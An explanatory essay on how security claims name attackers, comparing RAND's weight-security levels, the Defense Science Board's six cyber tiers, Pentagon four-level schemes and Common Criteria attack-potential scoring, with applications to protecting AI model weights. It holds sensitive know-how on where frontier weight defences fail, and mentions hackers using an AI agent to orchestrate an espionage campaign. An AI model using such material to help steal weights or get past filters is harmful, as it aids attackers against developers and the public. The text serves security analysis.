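# Attacker capability tiers: how security claims name the adversaries they cover

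## Why a security claim has to say which attackers it covers

Attacker capability tiers rank adversaries by what they can do, usually from amateurs up to national intelligence agencies. Governments, standards bodies and technology companies use them to state which attackers a system can withstand. Developers of artificial intelligence use them too, mostly to describe how well they protect their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere without the developer's safeguards.

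If a large AI developer wrote today that "the model's weights are secure", the claim would very probably be true against a hobbyist who tries well-known exploits on many targets at once but, as far as anyone outside can tell, false against a determined intelligence agency. In December 2026 two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below the third of the five security levels that RAND (2024), an American research institute, drew up for model weights. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that this is enough to keep out crime syndicates but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems, but it does not seem to dispute the main point. In August it had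 conceded that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet protect its weights against states with novel attack methods, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

So the sentence is neither true nor false until somebody names the attacker. Even the part about hobbyists needs some care. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* describes how three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. Breaking into a company is not the same as reaching its weights, and the researchers were professionals rather than hobbyists, but a team of three is far smaller than an intelligence agency.

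*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, argues that a claim of defence that doesn't state the attacker is often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. It is impossible to refute if the defender can dismiss every breach by saying that the claim didn't cover that attacker. But if the claim covers every conceivable attacker, including one who controls the building where the system runs, it can be refuted without a test.

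### Claims, exclusions and safety cases

A security claim is a statement that a system withstands certain attacks by certain attackers. Engineers usually derive it from a threat model, a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

An exclusion is a stated class of attackers that the claim does not cover. Designers cannot work without exclusions, though an exclusion can look like an admission of weakness and sometimes is one. *SSL and TLS*, a book on the protocols that encrypt web traffic, warns that designers who never decide which attacks to ignore typically become deadlocked trying to counter every possible threat. Designers of internet protocols therefore generally assume that the computers at both ends of a connection are secure. Encryption in transit does little for someone whose laptop a thief already controls, and the designers never claimed otherwise. An exclusion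 limits what a company promises, but it does not imply that the company is indifferent to theft by an excluded attacker.

Security claims also serve as steps in larger arguments, such as safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Suppose a developer argues that its model will not help anybody build a biological weapon because filters block the dangerous answers. This argument holds only against people who cannot steal the weights and run the model without the filters. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report accordingly lists weight security among the measures that reduce the risk of its stronger models contributing to chemical and biological weapons. If the weight-security claim excludes some attackers, the developer has to address them in another way, for instance by arguing that a state able to steal the weights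 has little need of the model's help with weapons.

### Three ways to name an attacker

An identity label describes attackers by who they are or whom they work for. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers misuse the company detected, uses such labels: criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state-run propaganda bodies, politically motivated individuals, and groups the company suspects of working for a government. These labels are quick to read, and they suit prosecutors and diplomats, who have to act against somebody in particular. But they carry little information about skill, and a spyware vendor may well be better equipped than the intelligence services of many small states.

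A capability description covers attackers' skill, staff, money, time, equipment and access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to protect against institutions with ample resources, state-level infrastructure and skills years ahead of anything publicly known. It names no country in that description and uses the word "state" only as a measure of size.

One can also describe attackers by the techniques they use. The usual reference is MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that assigns an ID number to each known attack technique. Anthropic mapped 13,873 observations of malicious activity to the catalogue's categories and found that it had no ID for using an AI agent to orchestrate techniques. Such an agent distinguished an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. The campaign received the maximum risk score of 100, although the attackers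 used about as many techniques as medium-risk actors did. Defenders can observe techniques in logs, but the catalogue lags behind newly invented ones.

Real claims mix these vocabularies. Anthropic's list of exclusions for weight security, for example, refers to state programmes, groups with state-level resources and novel chains of software flaws.

### What a tier scheme adds

A tier scheme is a list of attacker types in which each class is meant to be more capable than the one below. RAND sorts attack operations into five classes and stipulates that each includes the capacities of all the classes below it. A developer who claims protection against the fourth class therefore also claims it against the lower three, and a regulator can require protection against all four in one line.

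Ranking attackers on a single scale assumes that they differ by degree. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since its scheme combines funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and existing access to the target into one ranking. For example, it puts a disgruntled employee with a valid login but no custom malware in the same middle class as a crime syndicate with custom malware but no login. RAND groups them because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though it concedes that the necessary measures overlap only in part. Here the scale ranks the investment required of the defender at least as much as the attacker's abilities.

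### Stealing the weights and misusing the model

When AI developers write about attackers, they repeatedly address two problems, which are weight theft (stealing the model weights) and misuse (using a model to cause harm through the access its developer offers). Anthropic addressed them separately when it launched its model Claude Opus 4. It intended filters and monitoring to stop users from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to keep the weights inside the company.

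Theft and misuse are quite different tasks for an attacker. A thief has to get into the developer's systems and carry out a file that may run to terabytes, which is why one of Anthropic's controls limits how fast data can leave. A misuser needs an account and a way to word requests that gets past the filters. A thief who succeeds no longer faces those filters. RAND judged in 2024 that the thief would then need only computing power, at an estimated cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. RAND's analysis excludes misuse through legitimate interfaces, so a high RAND level is no evidence that a model resists misuse.

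Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is hard to classify as either theft or misuse. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models through ordinary interfaces, cloud providers and resellers. Such distillation copies no weights, but RAND still lists it among the ways of attacking them because it counts mimicking a model as well as copying it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects outright theft to become more attractive as developers close the legitimate routes to a model's abilities.

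The important measure for misuse is uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 were meant to stop extended help that goes beyond what people can manage without a language model, not to withhold commonly available information such as the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent. Uplift depends on who is asking. An explanation that saves a novice a year of failed attempts may be no help to a state weapons laboratory, so a claim about misuse has to name the attacker, just as a claim about theft does.

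### Insiders, zero-days, proxies and attribution

An insider is someone who already has authorised access to the organisation or system. Anthropic calls insiders "sophisticated" if they have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of their hacking skill. It is not always clear who counts as an insider. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software call a model, and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of these was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable models. The contractors did not gain access to any model weights. They were insiders on the labelling platform but not with respect to the models they used,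 so a security claim that excludes "insiders" without defining the term leaves it unclear whether attackers like them are covered.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install. Access to zero-days comes in degrees, although having them is often treated as the mark of a serious attacker. RAND separates finding and exploiting individual zero-days from having direct access to them at scale, and the experts it consulted differed widely on how feasible direct access at scale is for different attackers.

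A proxy is a private person, company or group that attacks on a state's behalf. (The American agencies use the word differently, for a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from.) The same group may steal for itself one month and for a ministry the next, using the same tools, so a label based on the attacker's identity would have to change from one month to the next.

Attribution, which means finding out and showing who carried out an attack, is seldom beyond dispute. Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes* reports that Anthropic blamed the campaign of November 2025 on Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that China's foreign ministry accused the company of making accusations without evidence. Such disputes are a rather serious problem for security claims. Suppose a company claims to withstand everyone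 except states, and somebody steals its weights. The theft disproves the claim only if the thief wasn't working for a state. Nobody can tell whether that is so until the attribution is settled, and the company has an obvious interest in the answer.

### Five tests for a scheme

An AI security claim can use either capabilities and resources or identity labels, such as "state actors", to describe the attackers it leaves out. Five tests help decide which works better.

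One advantage of describing attackers by their capabilities is that testers can simulate them. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues, who worked on a system for preserving digital library collections, argue in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary* that designing a defence typically involves simulating the adversary too, based on an assessment of its capabilities. A company cannot hire a foreign intelligence service to test its defences, but it can hire ten specialists, give them six months and a budget, and see how far they get. This advantage shrinks towards the top of the scale, because no contractor sells expertise that is years ahead of the public state of the art.

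An outsider can only partly check a security claim. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but cannot show that an arbitrary system is secure. A hundred failed break-ins are evidence about the hundred attackers who tried. How much an outsider learns also depends on what the company discloses, which is why there is a dispute over RAND's assessments. In its August report, Anthropic listed ten controls on its weights and redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

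How a security claim ages depends on whether it defines attackers by identity or by capability. A claim that covers "criminal groups" can become false when criminals acquire better tools, even if the company changes neither its defences nor the claim's wording. If the claim instead covers a team with a fixed set of skills and tools, it can stay true while a growing number of real attackers exceed that level. RAND cautions that its scores estimate current feasibility and that some may change substantially.

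A tier scheme should account for insiders and proxies. A scheme that measures only resources will tend to misplace an employee who has extensive access but little money, and one that sorts attackers only by employer or country will have trouble placing a criminal group funded by a state.

Readers also need to know which attackers a security claim leaves out. The *Threat Modeling Guide* from W3C, the web standards body, recommends threat models partly because they help reviewers find the assumptions, limitations and remaining threats without reconstructing the reasoning. Shorthand can hide this information. If a company announced only "RAND level 2", most readers would not know that this level excludes insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

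## The Defense Science Board's six cyber threat tiers

The Defense Science Board is a federal committee that gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, which the Pentagon need not adopt. In May 2011 the deputy secretary, William Lynn, asked the board for ways to measure and improve how well military systems would keep working under cyber attack. A 24-member task force worked on this for 18 months and heard more than 50 briefings. Its report was *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013).

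The members searched government, industry and universities for a metric that would directly determine or predict a system's security, and found none. They proposed a plan for developing better measurements, but in the meantime their only scale was for attackers.

### The tiers, their prices and the Board's examples

The scale has three classes of two tiers each. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit flaws that are already known. Those in Tiers III and IV have enough money and expertise to discover new ones, the zero-days described in the previous section. Those in Tiers V and VI create flaws, even in systems that are otherwise well protected.

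| Tier | Who belongs to it | The Board's example |
|---|---|---|
| I | People who rely on others for malicious code, delivery methods and a plan of attack | Phishing: malicious code in an email from an unknown sender |
| II | More experienced people who build their own tools from publicly known flaws | Spear-phishing: malicious code in an attachment that seems to come from someone the victim knows |
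| III | People who find and use unknown malicious code, are adept with rootkits (software that hides an intruder's presence) and steal personal and corporate data to sell to criminals | None |
| IV | Criminal or state teams of well-funded professionals who discover flaws and develop ways to exploit them | The Flame virus, disclosed in 2012 |
| V | State actors who tamper with commercial products during design, manufacture or delivery | Modified hardware inserted into the target |
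| VI | States that combine cyber operations with all their military and intelligence capabilities, and can do so at scale | The same, with spies and physical access to help |

The Board drew the tiers as a pyramid because fewer attackers can operate at each higher tier, and it gave dollar figures for the nominal investment each tier requires. Tier V and VI attackers can invest billions of dollars and years of work. The prices of ready-made attack toolkits, which sell for $40 to $4,000 on web forums and the black market, give some idea of the investment needed at the bottom. These toolkits let almost anyone exploit a known flaw that the defender has not fixed. The Board describes the attackers in between simply as better funded.

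Forty dollars is the price of a tool, while the billions pay for an organisation that can run many operations at once. A single operation may cost a small fraction of that organisation's budget, so a system isn't safe from Tier VI merely because nobody would spend billions on attacking it.

In most of its examples, the Board rates a technique or a piece of software, then infers what kind of attacker is behind it. It put Flame in Tier IV because such complex software most likely required a well-funded professional team. It gave the same rating to the malware used in a 2008 breach of classified Pentagon networks, which began with an infected flash drive.

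The Board took its example for the top tiers from the Cold War. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents put hidden devices in sixteen IBM Selectric typewriters bound for the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad, installing them as the machines passed through customs. Each device replaced a support bar, looked the same from outside, and sent nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. It transmitted in bursts to defeat American detection equipment and used parts of the typewriter as its antenna. American security staff were used to finding hidden microphones and assumed that the Soviets used only audio devices. They learned of the operation through a tip from another country's intelligence service. About 25 engineers from the National Security Agency then worked six days a week with X-rays to find the modification, and they argued at first over whether the odd circuits were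 IBM's own. The Americans called the affair Project GUNMAN.

The Soviets added the weakness themselves, so the embassy could not have found it by searching IBM's design for flaws. The Board thought a modern version of this attack was very feasible. An attacker could put a malicious chip inside a genuine chip's packaging, where it would pass every test and stay dormant until it received a trigger, such as a particular set of coordinates.

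### What changes from one tier to the next

The six tiers are harder to use as a ranking than a scale based on one quantity, because the criterion separating them changes several times. Tier II attackers are more skilled than those in Tier I because they can make tools as well as use them. The Board names scale as a major distinction between Tiers III and IV, meaning larger and better-organised teams. Tier V attackers create flaws instead of looking for them, as Tier IV attackers do, and must also be states. Scale also separates Tier VI from Tier V, but here it means the number of operations an organisation can conduct at the same time. Tier VI also adds spies, bribery, blackmail and close physical or electronic access.

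Even the boundary between Tiers II and III is less clear than the pyramid suggests. The executive summary groups Tier II with Tier I because both mainly exploit known flaws. But in chapter 2, the Board defines the lowest class as people who rely on others to develop malicious code, which excludes Tier II attackers because they can write their own. A claim to withstand "the lowest class" could therefore include or omit Tier II, depending on which definition the writer used.

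The definitions of Tiers V and VI make being a state a condition of membership, so they partly describe who the attacker is as well as what it can do. The Board characterises Tier V by the insertion of modified hardware for later exploitation. It also notes that criminals routinely replace the card readers on cash machines with altered ones to steal customers' data, yet a criminal gang cannot belong to Tier V by definition. Card skimmers are clearly less capable than Soviet intelligence, and "state" seems to stand in for the money, patience and access that the technique alone doesn't capture. A definition could list those things directly, and it would then also cover a company or criminal group that acquired them.

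State attackers can fall below the top tiers. The Board believed that only a few countries, such as the United States, China and Russia, had Tier V and VI capabilities, and Tier IV explicitly includes state teams. A claim to be "secure up to Tier IV" would therefore have covered attacks by most of the world's governments, whereas a claim that excludes "state actors" covers none of them, although the two can sound much alike.

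One way to avoid the changing criterion is to stop ranking attackers on a single scale. *Cyber Prep 2.0* (Bodeau and Graubart, 2017), a planning method from the research organisation MITRE, describes attackers separately by intent, scope, timeframe and capabilities. A patient attacker with modest tools then gets a different profile from an impatient one with excellent tools, and nobody has to decide which ranks higher. But a profile is harder to remember or put into a contract than a number.

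### Three warnings about "secure up to Tier IV"

The Board's scheme lends itself to security claims stated by tier, though the Board did not certify systems that way. If an AI developer announced that its model weights were secure up to Tier IV, three warnings in the Board's account of the higher tiers would affect what the developer was promising.

The Board warned that higher-tier attackers use the lowest level of technique that achieves their aim, hiding among the mass of cruder attacks and avoiding exposure of their best methods. If Russian intelligence obtained the weights with an ordinary phishing email, the developer could not excuse the loss by pointing out that Russia is a top-tier attacker, because phishing is a Tier I method and the claim covers Tier I. The claim is therefore best read as covering attacks that need no more than Tier IV capabilities, whoever carries them out. On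 that reading, it has some value even against Tier VI attackers, since it implies that they would have to spend more and risk exposing methods they would rather keep secret. The warning also means that a developer who finds only crude attacks in its logs cannot infer that only lower-tier attackers are interested.

States may also use outsiders as proxies, which gives middle-tier organisations access to higher-tier capabilities. The Board admitted that this blurs its own distinctions, especially in countries that separate the state from commercial life less strictly than the United States does. Suppose a criminal group that normally operates at Tier IV steals the weights using a component that a state sabotaged in the factory. The theft refutes a developer's security claim about Tier IV groups but falls outside a claim about Tier IV capabilities, because the group used a Tier V capability.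 The developer would have to say beforehand which kind of claim it was making. Contractors who hack for a state raise the same difficulty.

The remaining warning concerns scale. The Board conceded that an attacker with Tier VI methods and enough time could penetrate almost any target, but doing so is expensive, and Tier VI attackers are distinguished by having the funding, people and equipment to do it many times. This hardly affects a claim that stops at Tier IV, which excludes both higher tiers, but it does affect how much the rarity of such attacks should reassure a system's owner. Limits on scale protect a system quite well if it is the thousandth most attractive target but hardly at all if it is the most attractive, and a developer with some of the world's most valuable weights is probably closer to the latter. A claim that a single system withstands Tier V but not Tier VI would also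 be hard to interpret, because much of the difference between the two tiers is how many other systems the attacker can reach.

### Defending against some attackers and deterring others

The Board used the tiers to decide where defence was worth the money, not to grade products. It judged that properly executed defences could stop Tiers I and II. Against Tiers III and IV, the military had to limit the damage after a break-in as well as close known flaws. Full defence against Tiers V and VI was impossible, so the country had to deter those attackers by threatening retaliation.

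The Board considered deterrence feasible because the top-tier attackers were a few states with much to lose, and because it was confident that the United States could attribute an attack big enough to threaten the country's existence. Terrorist groups and lone attackers might not care about retaliation, but the Board placed them in the low and middle tiers, where defence might work. This approach assumes that the most capable attackers are always states with much to lose. Neither defence nor deterrence would work against a group with Tier V capabilities and nothing to lose, and the tier definitions don't include such a group.

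A threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons still work after the attack. The Board therefore wanted to protect nuclear forces and a small, separate part of the conventional forces against the top tiers. One example was 20 aircraft, designated by tail number, out of a fleet of hundreds. These would stay isolated from the rest and take on no other missions. Submarines with long-range cruise missiles were another candidate. The Board considered it neither feasible nor affordable to protect every system to this standard.

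The Board limited top-tier protection to the nuclear and selected conventional forces because of its cost. It estimated that better defences against low- and middle-tier attackers would cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months to put in place. Protecting the selected forces against the top tiers would cost more than $500 million a year and take three to five years, even though it covered far fewer systems. Two identical aircraft could therefore have different security claims, one covering Tier VI and the other not, because their missions differed in importance.

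For most of the force, even a claim to withstand Tier I and II attacks would have been false at the time. The Defense Science Board reported that Pentagon red teams, which attack their own side's systems as a test, always got into military networks with Tier I and II methods. They often caused so much disruption that the organisers had to restart the exercise without the cyber attack to get anything else done.

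### From six tiers to named countries, and to four tiers

The Defense Science Board's later reports made little use of the tier numbers. In *Cyber Defense Management* (2016), a new task force cited the 2013 study but organised its advice by management task, such as collecting data on attacks and automating network upkeep.

The Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017) returned to the division between defence and deterrence, and this time named specific countries. The task force concluded that Russia and China would be able to launch catastrophic attacks on American infrastructure for the foreseeable future, so the United States had to rely heavily on the threat of retaliation against them. It concluded that the United States could and should deny Iran and North Korea that ability. Other actors, including some states, could do serious harm through an accumulation of small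 attacks. The report kept the small protected force as a "thin line" of strike systems. It also kept "top tier", but only as a phrase meaning Russia and China.

The Board had good reason to name countries, because retaliation has to threaten something that particular leaders value. Planners must therefore know who those leaders are and be able to show who carried out an attack. The Board pointed out that defences and resilience can work against several adversaries and don't depend on confident attribution. A claim that model weights are secure is a claim about defence. An AI company can't threaten a thief's government with military retaliation, and its defences work equally well or badly whatever the thief's nationality. The argument for naming countries in a deterrence plan therefore gives little support to naming them in a security claim. Names also become outdated, as the label "criminal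 groups" does. The task force expected Iran and North Korea to gain power from cyber tools that they developed or bought.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, kept using tiers, though not these six. Davidson, Pitcher and Correia, in *New DoD Approach on the Cyber Survivability of Weapon Systems*, a briefing by officials of the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's chief information officer, remarked that numerous tier models existed. They had obtained support for declassifying a standard one with four levels:

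- Nascent attackers have little or no organised cyber capability.
- Limited attackers use publicly available tools against easily accessible, unencrypted networks.
- Moderate attackers use customised malware, reach more isolated networks and can briefly disrupt critical infrastructure.
- Advanced attackers conduct long, complex operations that combine several kinds of intelligence work to get into high-value networks.

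None of these definitions contains the word "state". The sponsor of a new weapon selects the level of attacker it must withstand. The sponsor then combines that level with the importance of the mission, the system's dependence on computers and the harm a breach would do to reach a risk category, which determines the wording of the requirement. In the model text for one of the higher categories, the system must survive attackers ranging from amateurs to well-resourced adversaries "at a nation state level", who exploit known and unknown flaws and can stealthily implant new ones. These three kinds of flaw match the Board's three classes, although the officials did not credit the Board. As in the SL5 standard, "nation state" is only a measure of size here.

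This approach has lasted, and the guide behind it reached its third version in July 2022, according to *DoD's Cyber Survivability Endorsement* (Pitcher, 2023). Country names are again used alongside the tiers. After American agencies had publicly attributed cyber threats to Russia and China, Pitcher told SIGNAL, the magazine of a military communications association, "We can now say Russia; before, we had to wink." Naming a country lets designers prepare for its known methods, while the tier still sets the level the system must meet.

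Because both schemes are in use, a tier number alone can mislead. Tier IV is the highest tier in the Joint Staff's scheme but two below the highest in the Board's, so a contractor who promised security "up to Tier IV" could mean protection against the most capable intelligence services in the world, or only against organised criminals and states with middling capabilities.

The Pentagon also uses the four levels to report test results. DOT&E, its office for operational testing, found that the outer boundaries of military networks had become much better at stopping nascent and limited attacks. But red teams imitating moderate or weaker attackers still routinely got inside and stayed undetected for long periods. In its fiscal year 2022 assessment, DOT&E added that the department had only a limited ability to test against red teams portraying nation-state attackers, the top level, because it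 lacked the people and resources.

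## Common Criteria attack potential: scoring the attack in points

The Pentagon's schemes describe each tier of attacker in a sentence or two, so people can disagree about where a given attack belongs. Civilian certification bodies try to settle such disagreements by scoring attacks. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products such as smart cards and operating systems, evaluators give an attack points for what it requires of the attacker. The total determines which certificates the product can still earn.

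The nations that agreed to recognise one another's certificates developed and maintained the scheme's documents, according to the foreword of Common Criteria (2022), the first major revision since 2017. ISO publishes the same text as ISO/IEC 15408 and the evaluation method as ISO/IEC 18045. Certification bodies stopped accepting most new evaluations under the previous edition after 30 June 2024, according to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by the evaluation laboratory atsec. They will stop accepting the rest, which claim exact conformance to a published set of requirements, after 31 December 2026.

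### The attacker in the certificate

A developer who wants a certificate writes a security target, which describes the product, the threats it should counter and the security functions that counter them. The developer also picks a level of vulnerability analysis, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, which determines the attacker's strength. The evaluators' manual, Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), pairs each level with an attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack needs. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 cover attackers with Basic attack potential, AVA_VAN.3 Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 Moderate and AVA_VAN.5 High. A laboratory then tries to break the product as an attacker of that strength would.

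The level also sets how thoroughly the laboratory searches for weaknesses, so two levels can cover the same attacker. For AVA_VAN.1, the evaluators search public information for known flaws, and for AVA_VAN.2 they add some unstructured analysis of their own. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, they are also expected to read conference papers and university theses. At the top two levels, they analyse the design documents using a method planned in advance. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 products therefore make the same claim, but the evidence for it differs.

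### Five factors and their points

Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the results.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several distinct fields 8 |
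| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first search for a flaw to the end of the attack. Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it with other firms under a confidentiality agreement, "sensitive" if it stays within particular teams, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. Equipment is "specialised" if an attacker can buy or build it without undue effort, and "bespoke" if it has to be specially made, its distribution is controlled, or it is very expensive.

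The window of opportunity measures how long the attacker needs access to the product and how many copies of it the attack uses up. "Easy" means less than a day and fewer than ten copies. "Difficult" means at least a month or at least a hundred copies. Another entry, for no window at all, rules the attack out whatever its other scores. For example, if the owner changes a key every week and the attack takes two weeks, the attack fails. A certificate that relies on this entry holds only for owners who actually change the key.

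The total places the attack in one of five bands. The last column below gives the highest level a product can meet if the easiest attack that works against it falls in that band.

| Total | Band | Highest level met |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |

Each band refers to the attacker who can succeed, so a product with a successful attack in the Moderate band resists only attackers below that band.

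### One attack, scored twice

Suppose a company seeks an AVA_VAN.3 certificate for a small device that stores its owner's secret network login key. An expert discovers that the device's power consumption reveals the key. Developing and carrying out the attack takes three weeks (4 points) and an expert (6). Public information is enough (0), the attacker needs a handful of devices for less than a day (1), and power-analysis tools count as specialised equipment (4). The total is 15, which is Moderate, so the device can get an AVA_VAN.3 certificate but not AVA_VAN.4.

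Now suppose someone publishes software that interprets the measurements, so that a proficient person can do the expert's job in the same three weeks. Expertise drops from 6 points to 3 and the total from 15 to 12, which is Enhanced-Basic. The unchanged device no longer meets AVA_VAN.3.

Attack-potential points depend on what is publicly available at the time of scoring, so a claim stated in points can become false when better tools spread, unlike a claim about a team with fixed skills and tools. This is awkward for the manufacturer but useful for the buyer, since the score falls when the danger rises, provided that somebody recalculates it. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) tells evaluators to search the public vulnerability databases again if 30 days or more have passed between their last search and the final report. The rule does not cover vulnerabilities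 that become public after certification.

### A score without a name

The attack on the device scores 15 points whether a student, a burglar or an intelligence officer carries it out. A claim about the Defense Science Board's tiers needs interpreting when a state uses an easy method. Under Common Criteria, an easy method that works gets a low score, which counts against the product no matter who used it. After a real break-in, evaluators can score the attack without knowing who was responsible, though they need a working reconstruction of it, which is often hard to produce.

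The table omits motivation, although the manual calls attack potential a function of expertise, resources and motivation. The manual's reasons are that motivation is hard to turn into a probability of attack and that the value of what the attacker wants is subjective. Developers consider motivation earlier, when they decide which level to seek. A maker of passport chips may well think about particular forgers and foreign intelligence services when choosing a level, but the certificate can state that level without naming them.

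An AVA_VAN.3 certificate also defines its exclusions by score rather than by named adversary, leaving out every attack that scores 14 or more. Evaluators may know of flaws in that range, which they call residual vulnerabilities, and still pass the product. According to the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security, evaluators need not test beyond the assumed attack potential, and they report residual vulnerabilities only for the next band up. The buyer of an AVA_VAN.3 product may therefore learn of a flaw that requires a Moderate attacker, but not one that requires a High attacker.

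Even the top certificate excludes many attacks. An attack that requires an expert (6), a month (4), a sensitive internal design document (7), easy access (1) and bespoke equipment (7) scores 25 points, so it could succeed against an AVA_VAN.5 product without contradicting the certificate. Any serious intelligence service could assemble those resources, and a rich criminal group that had bribed the right employee probably could too, but neither is mentioned in the certificate. The factors can add up to 57, but the scale makes no distinctions above 25, so it cannot separate well-equipped attackers from the most capable states.

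Another weakness of the scoring is that it makes no allowance for insiders who already have part of what an attack requires. Suppose an attack on a product takes a proficient person an afternoon with an ordinary laptop, but depends on a secret that only a few of the developer's employees know. Critical knowledge earns 11 points, proficiency 3 and easy access 1, for a total of 15. The attack would be difficult for outsiders, but one of those employees could carry it out in an afternoon. It still scores 15, and the product still qualifies for AVA_VAN.3.

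An AI developer that used the points system for a claim about weight theft would run into this problem immediately, because many of its staff know things about its systems that outsiders would have to steal. It could not get a Common Criteria certificate for the weights either, because the scheme certifies products, such as a module that stores encryption keys, and the security of the weights depends on a whole company's computers, buildings and people.

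### Trading one factor against another

Critics of point systems object that adding lets one factor make up for another, and it does here. A layman who needs more than six months, with public information, standard equipment and unlimited access, scores 19. A team of experts from several fields (8) also scores 19 if it needs a week (1), restricted documents (3), unlimited access (0) and bespoke equipment (7). Both attacks are rated Moderate.

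This scoring is easier to defend as a claim about attacks, because an AVA_VAN.4 product has to defeat both the amateur's attack and the laboratory's. It would be absurd as a ranking of attackers. Real attackers also substitute expertise or equipment for time. Common Criteria evaluators assume that such substitutions are possible and, where there is a choice, consider the lower-scoring combination. If experts could do in a week what takes the amateur seven months, the evaluators have to score both routes and use the lower score.

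The relative weights of the factors remain doubtful. Moving from restricted to critical knowledge adds 8 points, the same as replacing a layman with experts in several fields, and it isn't obvious why these should be equal. The manual says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies. Some of its choices are at least cautious. Time beyond six months adds no points, so an attack that takes a layman ten years still scores 19 and counts against an AVA_VAN.4 product. The manual also warns that several flaws, each hard to exploit alone, may deserve a lower rating together because one can make another easier to use, which scoring each flaw separately would miss.

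The charge of false precision is harder to answer. In the login device example, once the software has been published, an attack might use up twenty devices instead of a handful. Twenty falls between "easy" (1 point) and "moderate" (4), and the manual specifically allows evaluators to choose a value in between for that number. Since the other four factors add up to 11, an evaluator can follow the rules and choose 2, for a total of 13, so that the device fails AVA_VAN.3, or choose 3, for a total of 14, so that it passes.

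Even the manual's own example can be scored in two ways. A terminal accepts pass numbers of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. That leaves 5,026 four-digit numbers, and because the terminal locks after repeated failures, an attacker can try about 60 an hour and needs about 42 hours on average to find the right one. The manual gives this attack 1 point, for a layman with standard equipment and "easy" access. But an attack that lasts up to a week adds a point and so does easy access, which makes 2, unless access to the terminal counts as unlimited. The manual then places the attack below Basic, although its table starts Basic at zero. This terminal is too weak to pass under either score, but a one-point difference between 13 and 14 would decide whether a product is certified.

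Detailed guidance for each type of product can reduce the room for judgement. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) interprets the method for equipment such as tachographs, which record lorry drivers' hours, under the EU's Common Criteria scheme. The EU agency drew on experience from past evaluations and advice from industry. Manufacturers have an interest in how many points an attack is given, because the total determines whether their products pass, but they also know these attacks better than most people.

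### IEC 62443 and NIST: levels and separate scales

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems that run factories and power plants, doesn't use points. Its four security levels (SL1 to SL4, unrelated to RAND's SLs) combine an attacker's means, resources, skills and motivation. At SL2, the attacker has simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. At SL4, the attacker has sophisticated means, extensive resources, skills specific to industrial systems and high motivation. An attacker with simple means but high motivation doesn't fit any of the levels well.

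Two equipment makers' guides to these levels are much more alike on attackers' skills and resources than on who the attackers are. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a guide for customers, lists cybercrime under SL2, hacktivists and terrorists under SL3, and nation states under SL4. Phoenix Contact describes the SL3 attacker as an expert, possibly a company, who attacks for profit. A factory owner worried about professional extortionists might therefore buy SL2 equipment on one supplier's advice and SL3 on the other's.

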